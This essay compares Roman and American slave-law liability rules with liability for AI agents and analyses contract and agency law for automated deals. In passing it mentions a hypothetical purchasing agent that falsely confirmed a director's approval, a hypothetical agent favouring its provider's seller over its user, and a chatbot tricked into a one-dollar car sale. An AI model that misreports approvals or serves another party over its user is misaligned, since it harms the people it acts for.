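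Sometimes the ship operator's liability depended on the captain's intent. The jurist Ofilius considered a captain who borrowed money for repairs and kept it. If the captain had meant to spend it on the ship and changed his mind only after borrowing it, the operator had to repay the lender. If he had planned the fraud from the start and had not expressly said that the loan was for the ship, the lender bore the loss.

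If the master had neither ordered the deal nor appointed the slave to make it, the creditor could turn to the *peculium*, a fund that the master let the slave manage. It legally belonged to the master, though people commonly called it the slave's own. It could include cash, land, animals and even other slaves with funds of their own. Buckland thought the *peculium* made slaves more or less safe to deal with. The master could take it back whenever he liked, but if he did so to cheat creditors, the court still counted what he had removed as part of the fund.

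In a claim on the fund (*actio de peculio*), the master owed no more than it contained, and he first deducted whatever the slave owed him. The jurists justified the deduction by presuming that the master, as the creditor closest to the fund, would already have collected his own debt. Other creditors were paid in the order they won judgment. *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law* describes the *peculium* as the option for a master who wanted to limit his risk. He could not eliminate that risk with a notice, however. Paul concluded that a notice reading "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius" ended the master's liability for a shop manager but not his liability up to the value of the fund.

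The fifth claim (*actio de in rem verso*) covered any benefit the master had received. If the slave spent borrowed money on paying the master's creditors, propping up his house or feeding his household, the master had to repay that amount even if the fund was empty. Grain bought for the household counted even if it burned in the master's granary before anyone ate it. Ornamental stucco did not count unless the master had agreed to it, because he shouldn't have to pay for a luxury he would not have bought. The creditor could take the stucco back if removing it would not damage the house.

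The last claim (*actio tributoria*) took away the master's right to be paid first. It applied when he knew the slave was trading with the fund and did not object. The master then had to share the trading stock, and any money from selling it, with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. If the slave ran two shops, Ulpian thought the customers of each should share only in that shop's stock, so that neither group recovered its losses from the other's goods.

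### One slave, two claims

Suppose a slave's *peculium* consists of trading stock worth 1,000 sesterces. The slave owes his master 200 and a supplier 1,500. He has also committed a wrong that cost someone else 800, and he would sell for 500.

If the master authorised the purchase, he owes the supplier 1,500. If he knew nothing about the trading, he deducts the 200 he is owed from the fund of 1,000 and pays the supplier the remaining 800. If he knew and raised no objection, he and the supplier split the 1,000 in proportion to their debts, which total 1,700, so the supplier receives 1,000 × 1,500 ÷ 1,700, or about 882, and the master about 118. The jurist Julian worked out a similar sum, in which a master who was owed 15 gold pieces took all 15 from a stock worth 30, when he should have taken 10 because other creditors were owed another 30.

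| What the master did | Claim | What the claimant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the purchase | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Knew of the trading and did not object | 1,500 | About 882 |
| Did not know of the trading | 1,500 | 800 |
| Did not know, but his household ate 300 worth of the goods | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Did not know of the wrong | 800 | 800, or a slave worth 500 |
| Knew of the wrong and could have prevented it | 800 | 800 |

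The supplier had to choose between sharing the stock and claiming on the fund, and sharing was not always better. If only 600 of the 1,000 was trading stock and the rest was savings, he would get about 529 by sharing, but 800 by claiming on the fund, even after the master's deduction. For this reason, Gaius thought the claim on the whole fund was usually better.

The claims for the debt and the wrong could also affect each other. Ulpian says in Scott's translation that a master who paid damages for his slave's wrong could deduct them from the *peculium*, but one who surrendered the slave could deduct nothing. Suppose the victim sues first and the supplier can claim only on the fund. If the master surrenders the slave and keeps the fund, he owes the supplier 800 and has 200 left. If he pays the victim 800 instead, the slave owes him 1,000 in all, which uses up the fund, and the supplier gets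 nothing. The master keeps the slave and the fund, together worth 1,500, and has 700 left after subtracting the 800 he paid. So it could be worth paying 800 to keep a slave worth 500, because the supplier bore the cost.

A master who supervised his slave loosely often did better than one who supervised closely. In the example, not knowing about the trade saves him about 82, and not knowing about the wrong saves him up to 300. The jurists partly corrected this by treating silence as consent once a master knew, but a master who really had not checked kept the advantage. Rewarding ignorance is a weakness in any system meant to last. The need for credit probably limited the problem, because a master who wanted a lot of it had to offer suppliers something better than a claim on the fund, which meant authorising the slave and accepting full liability.

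Roman law never treated slaves strictly as tools, because their choices changed who paid and how much. The captain who loaded marble instead of hemp took the contract outside his authority. The one who planned his fraud from the start could shift the loss to the lender, and the slave who ran away after a theft could leave the victim with nobody to sue. The master's authorisation and knowledge also mattered, but a defender of strict tool status might accept both, since they are facts about the master. A driver who knows that his brakes are faulty is in a worse legal position than one who doesn't, even though the car has made no choice.

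### What the slave faced

A victim could not bring a civil claim against a slave, but could sue him for the wrong once he was free. The jurists debated whether his master's involvement excused him. Celsus thought that the *lex Aquilia* excused a slave who had obeyed an order, since he would have been put to death for refusing. He believed that slaves had been expected to disobey such orders under the older Twelve Tables. Ulpian preferred Julian's view that the master's liability was additional and did not excuse the slave.

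Slaves also faced punishments that no payment by the master could replace. Under the Twelve Tables, a slave caught stealing was flogged and thrown from a cliff, while a free thief was flogged and handed over to his victim. The praetors later replaced both penalties with a payment of four times the value of the stolen goods. After a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome, in AD 61, the Senate debated the old custom of executing every slave who lived under the same roof and, according to the historian Tacitus, decided to follow it. About 400 people died, most of them innocent. Deibel notes that most Roman slaves suffered inhuman treatment, including beatings, sexual exploitation and torture.

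Ulpian discussed a slave living alone in a house from which something falls on a passer-by. He did not think the victim could claim against the master, either for a wrong or on a contract, but he thought a judge should use his special powers to punish the slave. The law could therefore hold the slave responsible and still leave the victim without compensation. Punishing a slave for breaking the law treats him as someone with duties. This departs from ordinary as well as strict tool status, because even ordinary tool status rules out duties for an AI agent.

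### Roman rules as a guide for AI

Heine and Quintavalla think modern lawmakers can learn from the six contract claims because the Romans faced a similar practical problem. A master wanted the benefit of letting his slave make decisions but could not predict or supervise everything the slave did, and outsiders would deal with the slave only if somebody answered for the result. Heine and Quintavalla don't propose copying the claims, and they say the analogy does not settle whether an AI system should be a legal person.

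They apply several of the claims to modern problems. Under the rule for shop managers, the owner of an AI system would answer for the tasks it was supposed to perform, and its producer or programmer might be liable for anything else. They suggest using the rule on benefits when a person and an AI system work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them caused a loss. An owner who gained from the work would then have to pay. They apply the sharing claim to pricing systems that collude, whose owners would have to contribute to a common pool for people who lost money.

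Historians disagree about the order in which the claims appeared. Most think that the limited claims came last. The historian Luuk de Ligt argues that praetors introduced limited liability first, as a cautious step from a system in which masters owed nothing, and added full liability later. Heine and Quintavalla admit that the evidence is too thin to decide. They conclude that lawmakers can start with either limited or full liability, depending on whether they care more about encouraging new businesses or protecting the people who deal with them, and that several remedies together work better than a single rule.

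The case for several remedies is persuasive, because the Roman claims covered different situations and a creditor who failed under one could often use another. Some of the individual parallels are weaker. When a Roman slave went beyond his appointment, the creditor fell back on the fund or on any benefit to the master. The creditor had no claim against whoever had trained the slave, so Roman law offers no model for passing liability to a developer. The rule on benefits would also leave many victims undercompensated. If two firms' pricing software colluded, earning the firms £1 million but costing their customers £1.5 million, repaying the gains would leave a third of the loss uncovered. The Roman sharing claim divided existing stock, whereas a pool for victims of collusion would be empty until somebody paid into it.

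The six claims also protected people who had chosen to deal with a slave and could have refused, asked for the master's authority or charged more for the risk. Several examples in Heine and Quintavalla's article, such as care robots that injure people, involve victims who made no such choice. The relevant Roman rule for them is noxal liability, which the article mentions only in passing.

Noxal liability worked as well as it did because slaves were valuable and no master could duplicate one. A master who surrendered an experienced shop manager lost the man's future earnings as well as his sale price, and had to buy or train a replacement. The victim received a slave he could put to work or sell. Neither effect holds for software that anyone with the files can copy, so seizing the agent in the purchasing case would achieve little. A court could hurt the manufacturer more by forbidding it to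 run any copy, but that would not compensate anyone for the lost data.

Copying AI agents also makes it hard to say what a claim should follow. A Roman victim's claim followed one slave to whoever had bought him. If a thousand copies of an agent are running when one of them does harm, and the developer replaces them all with a new version the next week, there may be nothing left that corresponds to that slave.

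Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge other differences, including that slaves could think and feel. The praetors could therefore consider how a rule would affect a slave's behaviour as well as his master's, whereas a liability rule gives an AI system no incentive. (The comparison also has moral limits, as American slave law shows.) The difference is clearest with the *peculium*, because some slaves used money from it to buy their freedom and so had a strong reason not to lose it on a bad bargain. A "digital peculium" for AI agents could copy the fund and its limit, but the people who put up the money would have to supply the care that a slave might have taken to guard it.

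## What happened when American law treated enslaved people as both property and persons?

Like Rome, the slave states of the American South classed people who made their own decisions as property, but they had few of the Roman remedies. Nearly all had inherited the English common law, which had no rules on slavery, so judges borrowed rules about freight, livestock, servants and criminals. According to the summary of his book *Southern Slavery and the Law, 1619-1860* (1996), the historian Thomas Morris found no coherent body of law that dealt only with slaves. Ordinary rules on inheritance, mortgages and sales applied to enslaved people alongside special statutes. A court could therefore treat an enslaved woman as property when settling her dead owner's debts and as a person when trying her for theft.

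### Passengers or packages

In the 1820s a steamboat called the *Teche* exploded and caught fire on the Mississippi, below Natchez. The survivors who reached the bank included four people owned by a man named Boyce. Another steamboat, the *Washington*, sent a small boat to fetch them, but it overturned and the four drowned. There was evidence that the *Washington*'s crew had carelessly set the steamboat moving as the small boat approached. Boyce sued the *Washington*'s owners for the value of the four people.

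In *Boyce v. Anderson* (1829), the US Supreme Court refused to hold carriers of enslaved people to the rule for common carriers, the businesses that transport goods for the public. That rule made carriers pay for any loss that was not an inevitable accident, so Boyce would not have had to prove carelessness. "A slave has volition", wrote Chief Justice John Marshall, and feelings that a carrier cannot entirely ignore. A crew can't stow him away like a package, and he may escape if left at liberty. Marshall concluded that a slave resembles a passenger, so the carrier is liable only for negligence or lack of skill. If the crew had acted purely out of humanity and expected no fare, Boyce had to show gross neglect. He lost the case.

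Marshall's argument about control doesn't fit the accident very well. Nobody had run away, and a person can't control an overturning boat any more than cargo can. The Court was making one rule for all enslaved people, much as English law makes one for all elephants, however tame. The rule departs less from strict tool status than the Roman rules on ship captains did. The drowned people's capacity to choose changed what Boyce could claim, although none of their choices caused the loss.

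### Absolute power and criminal guilt

In the same year, the Supreme Court of North Carolina decided *State v. Mann*. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman, Lydia, for a year. He started to punish her for a small offence, and she ran. When she ignored his order to stop, he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury that Mann was guilty if the punishment was cruel and disproportionate, because he had only a limited property right in her. The jury convicted him.

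Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction. He held that a master's power had to be absolute to make a slave's submission perfect, and that someone who hired a slave had the same power. Ruffin admitted that this was harsh, but he thought a person would work entirely for someone else's benefit only if she had surrendered her will, and that only uncontrolled authority over her body could make her surrender it. The antislavery novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe respected his candour, according to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*. Marshall had also reasoned from a slave's will, but he used it to reduce a carrier's liability rather than to let a master shoot a slave.

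Over the following decades, however, southern courts increasingly punished slaveholders for murder and extreme violence, as Johnson (1997) notes in *Inconsistency, Contradiction, and Complete Confusion*, a review of Morris's book. But prosecutions remained rare and usually came only after someone had died.

Criminal courts also held slaves responsible for their own acts. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a jury in Virginia convicted an enslaved woman of stealing a letter from a post office. The federal statute punished "any person" who did so with two to ten years in prison. A lawyer for her owner, Samuel Hairston, challenged the conviction. He argued that Amy was legally a thing, with no liberty for a court to take away, and that a jury of her equals would have to consist of twelve slaves. He also argued that imprisoning her would take Hairston's property for public use without compensation,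 and suggested whipping her and sending her back to work. The prosecutor replied that the judges only had to look at her to see that she was a person.

Chief Justice Roger Taney upheld the conviction. Two years earlier, in *Dred Scott*, he had written that black Americans could not be citizens, but he now pointed out that the Constitution repeatedly calls slaves "persons". He also worried that if the statute did not cover slaves, a criminal could train one to rob the mail, and might escape punishment himself because a slave could not testify against him. Taney wrote that a slave had a "twofold character", as property subject to her owner's rights and as a person who had to obey the law. Hairston had no constitutional right to compensation, because the risk of losing a slave's labour in this way came with owning slaves.

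Taney was less sure what a court should do if a statute imposed a fine. A slave could own nothing and could not make a contract to borrow the money, so jailing her until she paid might mean jailing her for life. Jailing her to make her owner pay would punish an innocent man. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* observes that this double status as both property and person placed obligations on enslaved people and gave rights only to slaveholders.

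### Why masters often paid nothing

Most southern courts rejected the idea that a master with absolute power over his slaves should be liable for whatever they did. Morris (1982) explores their reasons in *As If the Injury Was Effected by the Natural Elements of Air*. The title comes from an Alabama judge, who said in 1835 that many victims of slaves' wrongs were in the same position as if air or fire had injured them.

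An early example is *Snee v. Trice*, decided in South Carolina in 1802. Trice's slaves had lit a fire one still morning in a field they were clearing. The wind later rose while they were working elsewhere in the field, and the fire burned down Snee's corn-house. The court held that Trice, who had been away from home, owed nothing because he had neither known of the fire nor approved it. Judge Elihu Bay feared that a wider rule would leave owners "at the mercy of their numerous slaves", who could ruin them. He made an exception for slaves who practised a trade or ran a business that relied on public confidence.

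Judges had several common-law models for a master's liability for harm done by a slave, but none fitted. Owners of straying cattle were strictly liable for the damage, but a North Carolina judge refused in 1818 to apply that rule, because masters did not have to keep their slaves penned in. Courts in Tennessee and Missouri also rejected the rule on animals with known vices, because a slave was a moral agent responsible for his own wrongs. The remaining model was the law of servants, under which a master paid for a servant's negligence at work but not for deliberate wrongs he had not authorised.

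Recognising slaves as moral agents therefore made it harder for victims to get paid. The wrongdoer was responsible in theory but owned nothing, and his owner could say that someone else had committed the wrong. In an 1846 Mississippi case, an owner let his slave and another man's slave have liquor, knew that the two had fought, and went to bed leaving them together. He woke to find the other man's slave dead. The court thought he deserved blame but held that he owed the dead man's owner no compensation. A Roman master who knew of a wrong and could have prevented it would have owed the full amount. In 1855 the Mississippi Supreme Court repeated that an owner was not generally responsible for his slaves' wrongs, though he would be if he had ordered them to seize or kill someone.

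Judges gave reasons other than the fear of ruin. Ruffin, who had insisted on absolute power in *Mann*, refused in 1848 to make a master pay for timber that his slaves had cut on another man's land. He thought it unreasonable to hold one person answerable for another's wrongs, and noted that the slaves could face criminal charges. Bay wrote in *Snee* that experience had shown that other "salutary checks" worked better than damages. Morris suggests that he meant prosecuting the slave or complaining privately to the master, who as a gentleman would put things right, but neither would reliably compensate Snee for his corn.

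South Carolina retreated in 1838, when its court made masters liable for slaves' negligence in authorised work, just as for that of other servants. Some states went further:

| State | When the master had to pay | Limit on what he owed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, from 1838 | Negligence in authorised work | None |
| Arkansas | Criminal offences below felony, and other acts listed by statute | None |
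| Missouri | Offences listed by statute | Value of the slave |
| Louisiana | Any crime or civil wrong | Master could give up the slave, unless he had ordered the act |

Statutes made masters liable for only some of the wrongs their slaves committed. In 1854 the Arkansas Supreme Court found that a master owed nothing after his slave took another man's horse, because the statute did not list that wrong. The court invited the legislature to make masters liable for all such wrongs, up to the slave's value, partly to reduce resentment of slaveholders.

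Morris thinks this resentment helps explain why the states differed. Arkansas and Missouri had many white voters who owned no slaves and did not want to bear the cost of other people's. In Alabama and Mississippi, where slaves made up much of the population, judges paid more attention to relations between masters and slaves. Tennessee fits this pattern less well. One of its judges urged the legislature in 1835 to adopt the Roman rule of surrender in fairness to the non-slaveholding majority, but it never did. Morris suggests that Tennessee was more attached to the common law, though he admits this is speculative.

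### Louisiana's alternative

Louisiana had French and Spanish legal traditions, and its civil code made masters liable for all damage caused by their slaves' offences. A master could end his liability by abandoning the slave within three days of the judgment. The victim then had the slave sold at public auction, took the damages and costs from the price, and returned any surplus to the master. If the slave sold for $800, a victim owed $1,000 would be $200 short, while a victim owed $500 would be fully paid and the master would get $300 back. Under the Roman rule, the victim owed $500 would have kept a slave worth $800.

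In *Gaillardet v. Demaries* (1841), a hired slave drove a cart into a carriage, smashing the carriage and injuring a servant. The hirer argued that only the slave's owner was liable, but the court held that the victim could sue either of them. The hirer was liable for careless work done in his service, and the owner was liable because he owned the slave, regardless of whose orders the slave was following. A legislature might similarly divide responsibility for an AI agent between the company using it and the company that owns it, although this scheme would not cover a developer who sells an agent outright.

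The Louisiana rule also applied to owners who had tried to prevent the harm. Meredith Calhoun's overseers and other white men accused Antoinette Boulard of trading illegally with slaves and decided to drive her out. Calhoun argued against it, but his slaves, directed by the overseers, put her and her belongings on a flatboat, set it adrift on the Red River and burned down her house. In 1858, the court held Calhoun liable for her losses but refused to add punitive damages, because they could ruin an owner who had done nothing wrong.

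Even under strict liability, judges asked how slaves had behaved. In 1860 an owner sued after another man's slave killed his slave in a fight. The majority simply applied the code. Chief Justice Merrick dissented, arguing that the claim should depend on whether the dead man had brought the injury on himself through negligence or malice. Merrick borrowed the idea from railway accident cases, in which an injured person's own carelessness could defeat a claim. Under his approach, a slave's carelessness would have defeated the owner's claim for compensation.

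### Contracts without a contracting party

As Taney noted in *Amy*, a slave could not make a contract. A master could send a slave to make a deal on his behalf, but the contract was then the master's. Louisiana's code again resembled Roman law. It bound masters to deals they had ordered and to deals made in any business they had entrusted to a slave. For other deals, masters owed only as much as they had gained.

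The rule harmed slaves most when they tried to buy their own freedom. Johnson reports that in many states they had no legal capacity to make such a contract, to accept freedom left to them in a will, or to choose freedom when a will offered them the choice. A master who had promised to free someone for a price could therefore take the money and refuse. Several states nevertheless recognized a free black person's consent to become a slave.

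### Did the contradictions bring the system down?

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, see this history as a warning about AI. They argue that the law must make sense as a whole, and that treating enslaved people as persons in some respects and objects in others produced extreme incoherence "and ultimately war". They conclude that such mixed arrangements are untenable. They think classifying the AI systems of 2025 as objects is adequate, but that doing the same with much more humanlike systems could cause similar trouble.

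Their best evidence is the conflict between states. When enslaved people escaped to the North or lived there with their owners, courts had to decide which state's law determined their status. In *Dred Scott*, the Supreme Court tried to settle such questions, and its decision made the political crisis worse. Johnson cites the historian James Oakes, who argues that the contradiction mattered because enslaved people acted on it. In Oakes's account, their resistance forced southern courts to recognise them as persons in some respects, and fugitives then forced the question of emancipation into northern politics.

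But the dispute over fugitives set slave states against free states, and it would have arisen even if every southern court had agreed on the corn-house and stolen-letter cases. Within the South, the contradictions lasted for generations. Virginia had enacted in 1662 that children inherited slavery from their mothers, and in 1859 judges were still arguing over whether a slave was a person. War and the Thirteenth Amendment ended the regime in 1865, and no court had abolished it for being inconsistent.

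Morris's book describes inconsistent rules that were gradually changing, rather than a contradiction that had to end in collapse. He suggests that without the Civil War, slavery might have evolved into another form of dependent labour. Johnson points out that historians tend to see fatal contradictions because they know the war is coming. He prefers the word "confusion" to "contradiction", and thinks Morris credits judges with too much steady progress and overlooks how much enslaved people shaped the cases. Neither view is proven, because we can't know what would have happened without the war. But the rules lasted a long time, which is evidence against the claim that contradiction alone makes a legal status collapse.

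The inconsistency may even have helped slavery last. The legal historian Andrew Fede argues that judges' professed concern for slaves' humanity was a cover for slaveholders' economic interests. The economic historian Jenny Wahl argues in *The Bondsman's Burden* (1998) that southern judges generally made efficient rules, which protected property and helped keep slavery profitable. If they are right, judges switched between treating enslaved people as persons and as property because it was useful.

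A more consistent law would not necessarily have been better. Hairston's lawyer offered a consistent theory, in which Amy was a thing for every purpose. The regime left victims unpaid and contradicted itself, so it fails two of the tests for a legally stable arrangement, but it survived because the people who suffered most could not vote or sue. The rules on masters' liability changed more readily where the losers were white voters. People harmed by AI agents can vote and sue, so they are likely to challenge contradictions in tool status sooner if those contradictions leave them unpaid.

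### Limits of the comparison

Lydia, Amy and the four people who drowned were persons, and the law wronged them by treating them as property. People disagree about whether AI systems have interests that the law could harm. Alexander and her colleagues leave open whether future systems might be sentient and base their argument on legal coherence instead. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that no AI system has yet provided the kind of moral evidence that led the law to recognise more human beings as persons. He warns that equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising the achievement of human rights.

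Slaves and AI agents also differ in practical ways. Southern judges could refuse to make masters pay and still expect the threat of punishment to restrain slaves. Taney thought a slave feared prison as much as a free person did. A court that excused the deployer of an AI agent would have no such threat to rely on, so Bay's argument in *Snee* is even weaker for AI. His fear that liability would ruin masters is harder to dismiss, because an AI agent with access to many companies' systems could cause losses far beyond its deployer's means. But a deployer can decide what the agent has access to, and can switch it off without wronging anyone, at least if it has no interests.

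Chesterman also objects to using slave law as a model. He discusses scholars who draw on the Roman *peculium*, the fund a slave managed, to design limited liability for AI. He accepts that legislatures could create something similar, but says relying on "long discarded laws associated with slavery" is not the strongest argument for doing so.

A defender can reply that the proposals borrow only the rules on outsiders' claims, not the ownership of human beings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the *peculium* this way, as a model for requiring some AI agents to have capital or insurance to cover damage. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites Roman slavery more generally, as an example of the law using fictions to hold someone accountable. Chesterman himself notes that the argument from the *peculium* is based on its usefulness, not on any qualities of slaves.

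The reply works for a compulsory fund, since a legislature could justify one by pointing to unpaid victims without mentioning Rome. In that case, the history adds little support beyond showing that people once traded under such a rule. The reply is less convincing for rules that depended on what masters could do to slaves. Louisiana's surrender rule paid victims by selling a human being at auction, and Bay's rule in *Snee* probably assumed that someone would punish the slave. Anyone who borrows these rules for AI agents has to find another source of money for the victim and another way to prevent the harm.

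## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a deal or a promise?

Treating AI agents as tools is easiest to defend in contract law, where legislatures settled the basic rule long before AI agents could make purchases. A contract normally needs two parties who agree, but by the 1990s companies' computers were already ordering stock from one another without anyone reading the orders. Sellers needed to be sure that a buyer couldn't refuse to pay because no human had agreed to the order. Legislatures therefore counted the computer's order as the buyer's own.

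### Agreements that no human read

In the United States, the main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The section also covers contracts between a program and a person, such as a shopper on a website. The drafters explained in their official comments that the intention to make an agreement comes from the programming and use of the machine. They also called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and considered that person responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own.

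The drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions, but they mentioned that artificial intelligence might one day let programs learn from experience and devise new instructions. Courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to take account of the new abilities. The drafters did not explain whether their reason for holding the user responsible would still apply.

Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the Act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include modern AI agents, but points out that courts are left to decide when attribution is appropriate. A 2005 United Nations convention has much the same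 rule for international contracts. Its explanatory note adds the general principle that the person for whom a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message it generates.

These laws establish that a contract can exist, but they do little to protect someone whose software has made a terrible one. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish, goes further. Unless the parties agree on other rules, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent that normally pays 10p for a bolt suddenly offered £10, a seller who accepted at once probably could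 not enforce the deal, though a seller could enforce an order that was odd but plausible.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on automated mistakes is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by its staff stopped the software that supplied most of the exchange's prices. Other software then wrongly flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed money as having too little collateral, and it bought ether on their behalf at the best price still available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

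Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place. The majority of the court looked instead at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades. This was workable because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. Boonen had set the price of 10 bitcoin himself, as a fallback for when the exchange supplied too little data. The majority found that when he set it, he did not believe that anyone who accepted it would be making a mistake. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, by four votes to one.

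It would be hard to apply this test to the purchasing agent. Boonen had chosen the price, and he worked for the company that made the contract. The people who trained the purchasing agent's language model work for somebody else and know nothing about the bolts, while the manager who wanted the bolts did not choose the order. If the seller also uses an AI agent, and it accepts an absurdly high offer, the seller's staff can truthfully say that they knew nothing about it. The less they check, the more likely the seller is to keep the windfall.

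The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His approach and the Model Law's rule suit AI agents better because neither requires a human who foresaw the deal. But they make it less certain that a completed trade will stand. Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible, and traders who have already resold what they bought need to know that a court won't undo the purchase. Stock exchanges deal with this by publishing rules on when they will cancel trades far from the market price, and other automated markets could do the same.

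### A chatbot's advice on fares

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline seemed to suggest that its chatbot should be responsible for its own statements. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for his flights, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

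Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a "remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded him about $651 in damages, plus interest and fees.

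*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the Air Canada case as one of software promising a price that the airline did not want to offer. The tribunal decided it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given a customer false information on which he relied. The difference matters because a company can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took proper care, but that is no defence to a claim for breach of contract. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were easy because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions.

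A customer who knows that the software has made a mistake is less able to enforce the deal. In 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for a dollar. He would have struggled to enforce that deal under almost any rule on mistakes, because he had set out to trick the software. Some businesses honour errors anyway. Desai and Riedl mention an online business whose owner honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted.

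### What a program cannot owe

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, rejects a suggestion lawyers often make, that an AI agent be treated as a legal agent because it deals with outsiders on someone else's behalf. Legal agency begins when one person agrees that another will act for them under their control, and the other agrees to do it. Both must be legal persons. The commentary therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and treats a program's malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated it. It describes the law only "at present", which does not rule out a change.

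Without a legal agent, the user loses the protection of being bound only by authorised deals. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a legal agent's actual authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be needed for the job, and gives the example of sending an overnight parcel. Someone told to spend up to $100 and get the parcel there by 10 a.m. could probably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. If they spent $150, they would have to pay the extra $50 themselves. A user whose AI agent spends $150 has nobody to recover the extra $50 from, unless the provider is at fault or has promised to cover such losses.

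A principal can also be bound through apparent authority, when its own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the legal agent has authority. If there is no apparent authority either, the principal owes nothing under the deal, but the outsider can usually sue the legal agent for claiming authority they did not have. Without this personal liability, the rules would be unfair, because protecting principals from unauthorised deals would leave outsiders to bear the whole loss.

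Legal agents also owe their principals loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken that duty. With an AI agent, the user owes the seller $450 and may never find out about the cheaper offer.

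### Forty thousand bolts and three accounts

In the purchasing case, the tool approach and agency law agree about the bolts but probably not about the trade accounts. If the agent is a tool, the manufacturer has ordered forty thousand bolts with the wrong thread. The seller had no reason to think the thread was wrong, so neither the ordinary law of mistake nor the Model Law's rule on unexpected actions helps the manufacturer. The manufacturer has also opened three trade accounts and falsely confirmed that a director approved them. The boxes the agent ticked count as the manufacturer's statements, so it has to pay for whatever it bought on credit.

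A human purchasing clerk would also have bound the manufacturer to buy the bolts, because purchasing clerks appear to have authority to buy supplies. But clerks can't give themselves apparent authority simply by claiming to have approval. The House of Lords decided this in *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), where an employee said his company had approved a deal when it had not. *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993) leaves some room for argument. The Court of Appeal held the bank to a loan offer because a senior manager, who had no power to approve the loan, appeared to have authority to report that head office had approved it. But a purchasing clerk is much more junior, and the vendors had asked for a director's approval because a clerk's was not enough.

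| | AI agent as a tool | Human clerk | AI agent under the clerk's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bolts | Manufacturer pays | Manufacturer pays, and may have a claim against the clerk | Manufacturer pays |
| Accounts with false approval | Manufacturer bound | Manufacturer probably not bound, but vendors can sue the clerk | Manufacturer probably not bound, and vendors have no clerk to sue |

The last column shows the danger of borrowing only part of agency law. If a court applied the limits on authority to an AI agent, the vendors would lose their contract claim against the manufacturer and gain no claim against the agent. They could still demand the return of their goods, or payment for any the manufacturer had used, but not the profit they expected. The tool approach is clearly better for outsiders.

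It is also harder on the manufacturer, which is responsible for a statement that no human made or wanted. The usual justification is that the manufacturer could have prevented the problem by blocking the agent from opening accounts. But the vendors could also have prevented it by emailing a director. As AI agents become common, a vendor who can see that software filled in the form may struggle to claim that a ticked box showed a director's decision. Under the Model Law, a court could then hold that the vendor should have known it did not, and the manufacturer would not be responsible. Roman masters had a simpler way to protect themselves, which was to post a legible notice outside the shop. A company could similarly publish what its AI agent may and may not buy.

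### Replacing legal duties with software controls

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers to satisfy, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than as law for courts to apply directly to software. A human clerk stays within their authority partly out of fear of dismissal or a lawsuit, whereas software can be kept within its authority by the systems it connects to. One such control is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one system will accept from another. If a supplier's API accepts orders but not deletions, an AI agent cannot use it to delete anything. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than the law's control over a human agent. They also want developers to train models to be loyal to their users, and AI agents to explain their plans in advance so that users can catch mistakes.

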